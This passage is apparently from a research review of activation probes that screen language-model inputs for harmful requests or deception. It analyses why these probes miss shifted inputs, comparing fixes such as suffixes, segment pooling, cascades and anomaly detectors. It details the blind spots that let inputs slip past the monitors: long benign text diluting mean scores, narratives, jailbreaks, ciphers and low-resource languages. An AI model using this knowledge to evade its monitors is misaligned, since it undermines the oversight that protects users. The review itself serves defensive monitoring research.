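|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
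| None | – | 31% | – | 30% | – | 18% |
| Neutral | −0.4 | 22% | +0.8 | 35% | +0.6 | 36% (eight datasets) |
| A or B | +3.6 | 22% | +1.2 | 34% | +2.7 | 35% |
| Malicious or benign | +3.8 | 51% | +0.6 | 35% | +3.2 | 42% |

The malicious-or-benign suffix raised AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The A-or-B suffix, whose labels are meaningless, raised average AUROC by about as much, so David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called. At a strict threshold, however, the A-or-B suffix lowered recall on Llama from 31% to 22%, while the malicious-or-benign suffix raised it to 51%. A developer who compared only AUROCs could therefore have chosen the suffix that lowered recall.

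Averages also hide failures on individual datasets. On password-extraction attempts in the Mosscap dataset, the meaningful suffix raised recall on Llama from 4.9% to 31.6% but lowered it on Qwen from 14.9% to 0.5%. Some of the higher figures may be too high because the collection includes both AdvBench and HarmBench, which are closely related. This affects the probes with and without a suffix alike, so the comparison between them is still fair.

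On Gemma, the suffix seems to work by making the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly. For each dataset, David and Fomin computed the direction from the average benign activation to the average malicious one. Adding a classification suffix raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 to 0.90. A direction computed from the other datasets then separated a new dataset's attacks with an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.74. Any suffix, even one that didn't ask for a classification, produced most of this improvement, probably because the probe then always uses the same token in the same position. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well between datasets without a suffix.

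The suffixes also helped probes that pool over all tokens, but the request to classify added little. Averaged over four pooling rules and the main layer of each model, the malicious-or-benign suffix raised AUROC by 1.7 points, and an unrelated sentence about the ocean raised it by 1.5. An attention probe on Llama without any suffix had an AUROC of 0.928, close to the 0.936 of the single-position probe with its best suffix. A developer who already uses pooling therefore has less to gain from adding a suffix.

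David and Fomin tested generalization on new datasets, but they did not vary the format or length of the prompts. They describe any benefit for conversations, tool outputs, tables or code as a conjecture.

### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

The segment-level probe of He and colleagues is meant to reduce false alarms caused by technical terms, which would let the developer lower the threshold and so raise recall. During training, the probe averages token scores over every run of 16 consecutive tokens and scores the conversation by the mean of the eight highest averages. On benign conversations, an added penalty discourages large differences among the suspicious runs.

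The eight runs can overlap, so they need not come from different parts of a conversation. Eight neighbouring runs cover only 23 tokens, and one token with an extreme score raises all of them. The rule therefore requires less independent evidence than it seems to, though training may still teach the probe to avoid such extreme scores.

On plain text, He and colleagues report a 35.55% increase in recall at a 1% FPR over a strong earlier probe. This appears to be a relative increase, which would raise recall from, for example, 40% to 54%. For requests about chemical weapons, they tested a moderate shift by training on synthetic prompts and testing on prompts from human attackers. They measured AUROC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale to give more weight to strict thresholds. The segment-level probe gained 1.6 to 7.9 points, depending on the model. In a separate comparison with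 repeated runs, the gains were 1.7 to 2.8 points, and on Llama the variation between runs was about as large as the gain.

Using different activations made a bigger difference on the chemical requests. Replacing the residual stream with the output that each layer's small neural network adds to it improved the same measure by 6.6 to 12 points. But the best choice of activations differed between chemistry and biology, and for biology also between models, so a developer facing a new domain would have to guess.

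The segment-level rule helped little on ciphers the model had learned, the shift furthest from its design. Its AUROC there was almost the same as that of the other pooling rules. On general high-stakes conversations, it improved on the earlier probe by about a point at most and did slightly worse than the best alternative. It still raises false alarms in long expert discussions.

### Including the answer

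A request framed as a story may seem harmless but still lead to an openly harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in context as the model writes it. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time by chance. The reasoning behind the exchange classifier is sound, but these results are only weak evidence that it is an improvement.

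The exchange classifier in that test was a fine-tuned language model, but the researchers' probe follows the same principle. The probe also combines activations from every layer, and more attacks succeeded when it used fewer layers. Combining layers might help when a change of input moves the signal to another layer, as Ivanova found for Bashkir and Tajik, but the researchers tested it only on jailbreak attempts.

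Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposes response-time probing for prompts that already contain the beginning of a compliant answer. The method averages the activations of the first few answer tokens, which depend on the request as well as on the tokens themselves, and stops the answer if a probe flags the average. However, in a correction to the paper, Mitra reports errors in the evaluation code that leave the experimental results unsupported, so there is no valid evidence yet of how well the method works. If a harmful request is framed as a story, the first few tokens might only set the scene, so a probe that keeps running through the answer would have more chances to detect the harm.

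### A probe followed by a language model

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute decides the clear cases and passes the rest to one that uses more. The version Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between.

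When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. It also did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, which would mean sending Flash roughly 2% of prompts. Sending more than the best share raised the error again, since Flash also makes mistakes. The error bars are wide, and most overlap.

This error is the same weighted sum that the researchers used to set thresholds, so it could be lower only because there were fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write that the cascade also misses fewer attacks than the language model, but they cite only the weighted errors as evidence. They do not give the cascade's miss rate for any single shift, such as narratives or long prompts.

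A cascade can help a lot when the shift is moderate but very little when it is large. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and prompts scoring between 1.34 and 2.33 go to the language model. That range includes 8% of benign prompts. Suppose also that the language model catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives, whatever their form.

| Mean score of harmful prompts | Probe flags | Language model checks | Nobody checks | Cascade catches |
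|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (before the shift) | 75% | 20% | 5% | 93% |
| 2 | 37% | 37% | 25% | 71% |
| 1 | 9% | 28% | 63% | 34% |
| 0 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 8% |

The cascade catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts as the probe's upper threshold alone when the mean falls from 3 to 2. But if the mean falls to 0, the probe confidently clears 91% of the harmful prompts, and a better language model would not catch any of those.

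Cunningham and colleagues' system has the same weakness. In the month-long trial, the probe alone determined the outcome for about 94.5% of traffic. The final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, so the probe's mistakes can also affect the second stage. If the probe gave −3 and the classifier +3, the final score would be −0.3.

Running both monitors on everything would close this gap. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a language-model classifier did better than either alone, and better than two language-model classifiers. The probe's scores differed more from a language model's scores than two language models' scores differed from each other. They chose the weights for combining the scores on the test set, so the result is slightly optimistic, though equal weights did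 nearly as well.

Whether two monitors still make different mistakes after a shift is an open question. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 42.46% of narratives and prompted Flash missed 20.65%. A system that raised an alarm whenever either did would miss 8.8% if their errors were independent, and 20.65% if the probe missed everything that Flash missed. The published figures do not show how much the errors overlap. The system would also flag between 20% and 31% of the benign multi-turn conversations, and Flash would have to process every prompt.

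### Gains, costs and remaining losses

| Repair | Shift absent from its design | Gain | Cost | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts in training (Kramár and colleagues) | Narratives | Misses fall from 43.4% to 35.5% | 22 times the training cost | Over a third of narratives |
| Prompted probing (Tillman and Mossing) | Non-English text | Equal or better AUROC | A second pass over the text | No recall reported |
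| Malicious-or-benign suffix (*Prompted to Discriminate*) | New datasets | Recall rises by 4 to 24 points | 29 tokens per prompt | 49% to 65% of attacks |
| Segment-level probe (He and colleagues) | Ciphers the model had learned | No clear gain over other pooling | Almost none | False alarms in long expert discussions |
| Response-time probe (Mitra) | – | No supported result | A few tokens of the answer | Unknown |
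| Probe and second classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Ordinary shifts untested | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 3.5% of the older system's computation | Whatever the probe clears |
| Two-threshold cascade (Kramár and colleagues) | Several, reported only in combination | Lower weighted error | Flash on about 8% of prompts | Whatever the probe clears |

### Flagging unfamiliar activations

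A developer could also add a detector that sends a request for review if its activations differ greatly from those of familiar requests, whatever the probe's score. This detector can use differences that a linear probe ignores. In the two-number example from the first section, the probe's score is the first number. Suppose familiar benign requests lie near (0, 0) and familiar harmful ones near (3, 0). If a harmful request in a new form lands at (0, 50), the probe scores it as benign, but the detector flags it because it is far from both groups.

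If the request lands at (0, 0) instead, both methods miss it. Mitra argues more generally that any defence that acts only when an activation at one layer differs from a benign reference will miss inputs whose activations lie inside that reference. This argument doesn't depend on the faulty experiments. Mitra is concerned with people who craft such inputs, but the argument applies equally to inputs that end up there by accident.

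The main drawback is false alarms, because most unfamiliar requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of a million requests arrive in a new language and the detector flags them all. If 100 requests per million are harmful, as in the earlier example, reviewers would check 10,000 requests to find one that is harmful. Adding harmless requests in that language to the reference would stop the alarms, but harmful requests in the same language might then look familiar.

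Human reviewers could hardly keep up with the unfamiliar 1% of traffic, but the second monitor in a cascade could. If it already checks 8% of traffic, the extra 1% would raise its workload by about an eighth. The added requests would include some that the probe had confidently cleared. The second monitor would still have to work well enough in the new language to recognize the harmful request.

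## Are these adversarial failures, or do probes fail to generalize?

Most of the misses in the previous sections are failures to generalize, in the sense that nobody searched for inputs that would defeat the probe. This describes only how the inputs arose, and the same fault can make a probe miss both ordinary and adversarial inputs. A long stretch of harmless text lowers the probe's mean score whether a programmer pasted it in to get help with a bug or an attacker chose it after a thousand trials. A probe can also miss two ordinary inputs for unrelated reasons, for example because the model cannot read one and the threshold is too high for the other.

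To choose a repair, a developer needs to know what failed when the probe missed an input, which is a separate question from how the input arose.

### Four causes and their tests

| Possible cause of a miss | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model never represented the harmful content | Comprehension check: ask the model to restate the request | The model cannot restate the requests that the probe misses |
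| The signal is in another direction or at another position | Refitted probe: train a new probe on shifted data | The new probe works and the old one does not |
| The threshold no longer fits | Recalibrated threshold: reset it on shifted benign requests | Recall returns at the original false positive rate |
| The probe had learned a surface feature | Matched content: keep the feature and remove the harm, or the reverse | The score depends on the feature more than on the harm |

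Several causes can contribute to the same miss, and each test can mislead.

The comprehension check matters most for ciphers and low-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The main studies of probes in low-resource languages used models of this size, so the models probably did not understand some of the harmful requests in those tests.

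But a model that fails the check may still give a harmful answer. When the models failed it on requests in lower-resource languages, a judge labelled 53.7% of their answers harmful, compared with 63.8% for the same requests in English. The models may have understood more than they could restate, or the judge may have been too quick to label an answer harmful. Either way, a developer should not drop every request on which a model fails the check.

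Refitting a probe on the new kind of input tests whether the activations still contain a usable signal. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) applies this test to probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks did poorly, especially on long answers, but linear probes trained and tested on the same kind of data still did well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but encoded it differently than in the tasks the other probes were trained on.

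A refitted probe can fail because it learns a new shortcut or because it has too few examples. Aziz and colleagues usually got better results by keeping their direction from high-resource languages and setting a new threshold than by estimating a new direction for each low-resource language from a few examples. The new directions improved as the researchers added labels, so a poor result from a handful of examples is weak evidence that the signal is missing.

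A pooled probe may fail because of how it combines the token scores. If so, a probe refitted with the same pooling rule could also fail, even though the signal is present at some tokens. The better test is to keep the token scores and change the pooling rule.

Resetting the threshold is the simplest test, but a correction for one shift may not suit another. Aziz and colleagues trained classifiers with examples from one low-resource language and tested them on others. On Gemma, the mean F1 was 0.912 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 on the others, so nearly the same correction seems to work for all of them. On Llama, F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.628, which is lower than flagging everything would score. The added examples changed the classifier's weights as well as its threshold, so the experiment doesn't test recalibration alone.

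To test whether a probe relies on a surface feature, a researcher has to separate that feature from harm or deception. Kumar did this for uncertainty. Earlier work had found that a lying model's next-token predictions are more uncertain, so a deception probe might detect uncertainty instead of deception. Kumar removed the part of the probe's signal that uncertainty could predict, and AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across 12 tests. This rules out uncertainty as the main explanation, but not other features, such as the instruction to lie. Matched pairs, such as Schwarz's, control for several features at once, including topic and some of the phrasing.

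### The case for two separate problems

A probe can do well on a test of generalization, which measures average performance, and still fail against an adversary who searches for the worst case. For example, a probe that catches 99% of harmful requests in a new file format has generalized well, but someone who can try many versions of a request needs only one that the probe misses.

Progress on one problem also doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Kramár and colleagues greatly reduced misses on long prompts, but write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They suggest combining probes with measures that apply to users rather than to single prompts. Likewise, He and colleagues note that they did not test their segment-level probe against people who optimize their inputs to evade it. Kumar cites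 work in which inputs optimized against a probe reduced its recall to nearly zero.

On this view, results on unoptimized shifts say little about security against a determined attacker, and failures under attack say little about ordinary traffic.

### The case for one problem

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued the opposite for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They reasoned that if a classifier makes even a few errors on images with random noise added, there must also be errors very close to the original image, where a search can find them. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear boundary, such as a linear probe's.

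Take a harmful request with activation x₀ that the probe correctly flags. With threshold t, its distance from the boundary is

d = (w · x₀ + b − t) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The nearest activation that the probe would miss is just beyond this distance, in the direction opposite to w.

Now add random noise z to the activation. Each of its n numbers changes independently, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The score changes by w · z, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The probe misses the noisy version if the score falls by more than d‖w‖, so the error rate is

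μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

Random noise typically moves an activation much farther than the distance to the nearest error. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its length is about σ√n. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, that is 64σ, more than 27 times the distance to the nearest error. Noise this large still causes few errors because almost all of the movement is at right angles to w, whereas a search can move straight towards the boundary.

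By the same formula, the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million moves the nearest error only from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. A probe could therefore make very few errors under random noise and still have errors close to the original input.

Ford and colleagues found that most of the image classifiers they tested behaved roughly as the formula predicts, even though neural networks do not have linear boundaries. In one example, a classifier mislabelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a poodle. A typical copy was a distance of 31.4 from the original. The formula predicts that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

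They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ < 1/2 of noisy inputs wrong, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At a 1% error rate, that distance is again 2.33σ. For a given error rate, no boundary keeps errors farther from the typical noisy input than a linear one does.

Classifiers trained on adversarial images also made fewer errors under random noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to small adversarial changes. Several published defences that other researchers had shown to be ineffective against adversarial images did not help with noise either. Ford and colleagues conclude that the communities studying these two kinds of error seem to be working on essentially the same problem.

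### Where language shifts break the assumptions

The derivation assumes noise centred on the original activation, but a translation or a change of format can move many activations in the same direction. Suppose a harmful request is 3σ from the boundary, and a new language moves such requests 3σ towards the boundary on average, with the same random variation around the new position. The probe then misses half of the translated requests. Putting an error rate of 50% into the formula gives a distance of zero, but the nearest error is still 3σ from the original English request. A high miss rate under a language shift therefore does not imply errors close to the original request.

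Typing errors seem more like noise, but their effects don't follow a bell curve either. In the study by David and colleagues, the errors barely changed the scores of most malicious prompts but sharply lowered a few.

Activations also vary more in some directions than in others. If the variation still follows a bell curve, the formula for d holds as long as σ is the standard deviation along w. But the typical length of the disturbance could be much larger or smaller than 64σ, depending on how much the activations vary in other directions.

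A nearby point in activation space might not correspond to any text. Every pixel in an image can change by a tiny amount, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, and replacing one can move the activations a long way. Ford and colleagues could also assume that a slightly noisy image of a panda still showed a panda, whereas a rewritten request may no longer be harmful.

Even for images, the link was weaker for shifts that did not resemble noise. Training a classifier against small adversarial changes lowered its accuracy on the most severe reduction in contrast from about 85% to 55%. Ford and colleagues also found that a classifier of handwritten digits resisted small adversarial changes but did not generalize better to noise, which they attribute to its decision boundary being far from linear.

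So the view that adversarial failures and failures to generalize are one problem is partly right for probes. If a probe makes errors on some versions of a request, a search among those versions can find the errors. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that fixing one kind of failure will fix the other, particularly for shifts that move many activations together.

### Known jailbreaks and narrative search in the Gemini study

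The Gemini study allows a rough comparison between text that people designed as an attack and text that nobody optimized. Its test set includes published jailbreaks, which people developed to get past language models' refusals and did not tune to the probes.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% |
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% |
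| Linear, running average | 11.37% | 2.95% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.28% | 42.28% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.74% | 11.28% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% |

The attention probe missed only 2.40% of the jailbroken requests but 87.88% of the requests among long codebases, even though nobody had optimized those requests. Whether an input is adversarial therefore does not reliably predict how often a probe will miss it. The jailbreaks had a different target, so the comparison does not show that the probe resists attacks. The 17,108 test prompts also reuse several hundred requests, so they provide much less independent evidence than 17,108 separate requests would.

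The two linear probes suggest that an attack can succeed through an ordinary weakness. Both flagged about 1% of short benign prompts, yet the one that takes the mean missed far more of the jailbroken requests, probably because the added text diluted the mean, as codebases did. If so, the inputs were designed to attack the model, but the probe missed them because of a weakness that any long harmless text can expose.

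Pooling does not explain every result. The early AlphaEvolve design takes the maximum over tokens, which extra text cannot dilute, but it still missed 42.28%. The jailbreaks may have changed the activations on the harmful request itself, or the probe may have depended on features of plain requests. Kramár and colleagues do not test these explanations.

Narratives provide a more direct test of whether search matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, an attacking model had up to ten turns to rewrite each of 100 requests. After every turn, it was told whether its attempt had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The procedure was run 20 times per request and compared with repeating the first turn independently.

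If M of the N first attempts on a request succeed, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T

For example, if 4 of 20 attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 89%. Averaged over the 100 requests, independent attempts did better than the adaptive procedure for every number of turns above one. Showing the attacker a few successes and failures from other runs gave the adaptive procedure a negligible lead.

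Feedback from the monitor therefore added almost nothing. This fits the view that narratives expose a broad weakness, so the attacker did not need to find a few unusual inputs. But it is weak evidence about search in general, because the researchers tested one kind of attacker with ten turns, and a better optimizer might have used the feedback better. Automated tuning of the attacker's instructions did raise the success rate of single attempts.

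In their summary, Kramár and colleagues say that the iterative method was not significantly better than a single rewrite, but their detailed comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. Making ten independent attempts and keeping one that gets past the probe is itself a search, so the comparison shows that feedback did not help but doesn't test whether extra attempts did.

Replacing ordinary attention pooling with rolling windows removed most of the misses on long prompts but hardly changed those on narratives, so the two shifts evidently caused different faults. A developer can't work out what to fix from the label "failure to generalize", because it covers both.

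### Why low-resource languages have no single cause

Aziz and colleagues emphasize the threshold, while Balani and Panda emphasize the representation. Newer results suggest that both are partly right. *Minionese* (2026) reports that in all three models tested, harmful and harmless requests were less separable in languages with fewer resources, and that later layers did not restore the separation. It classifies most failures as mixed, because the model represented the harm but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In a few of the lowest-resource languages, the model seemed not to detect the harm at all. These results concern refusals, so a probe with a lower threshold might still catch some of the harmful requests.

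The direction itself may change little in some languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares harm directions fitted separately for English and several Indic languages in a multilingual model, and reports a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indic languages, or an angle of about 26 degrees. Tsatsos's probes kept working after rotations of about that size. But Ivanova's Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one at one layer, so the change is not small in every language and model.

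In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda never fitted a probe in the target languages, so their low AUROC in Amharic could mean either that the signal is nearly gone or that the weights learned from English no longer match it. They propose adding the English harmfulness direction to the activations and checking whether separation returns. But adding the same vector at the layer the probe uses would raise every score equally and leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC could change only if they added the vector at an earlier layer and the layers after it responded differently to harmful and benign requests. Fitting a new probe on harmful and closely matched benign requests in Amharic would be a more direct test.

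### Likely causes by shift

In the ratings below, evidence is strong if researchers changed the suspected cause, kept most other things fixed, and saw detection change substantially. It is moderate if several results agree but another explanation remains plausible, and weak if it is mostly indirect.

| Shift | Likely cause | Evidence | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English datasets | The probe learned surface features of narrow training data | Moderate: rewording removed false alarms, but nobody tested it on misses | Reword the missed harmful requests in other styles |
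| Ciphers | The model did not represent the content | Strong for five ciphers: frozen probes recovered after the model learned them | Use a model that reads the cipher without fine-tuning, and report recall |
| Low-resource languages | A mixture of poor comprehension, weaker separation and a threshold that no longer fits | Moderate, with conflicting results | Refit the probe with hard negatives, and report results separately for requests the model understands |
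| Requests rewritten as stories | Unclear: a weaker signal or a learned surface feature | Weak | Add harmless stories and refit the probe |
| Unchanged requests inside role-play | The signal fades between the request and the start of the answer | Moderate: researchers measured average differences, not recall | Run frozen probes at both positions |
| Long contexts | Averaging dilutes a signal that remains at a few tokens | Strong: a different pooling rule restored recall | Report misses separately for each position of the request |
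| Typing errors near the end | The edits disturb the token that the probe uses | Strong on familiar datasets: other read-outs lost much less recall | Repeat on other models, at the original threshold |
| Code, tables and other formats | The probe learned to associate layout with a class | Weak for harmfulness probes | Put the same harmful and benign requests in every format |
| New speaking styles, deception probes | An unsuitable layer, and to a lesser extent narrow training data | Moderate: training on styles helped, but the choice of layer mattered more | Choose the layer without using styled answers |
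| New kinds of lie, deception probes | The probe learned instructions, obedience or a direction specific to one kind of lie | Moderate: labelling rules also differ between datasets | Train on several kinds under one labelling rule, and test on a kind left out |
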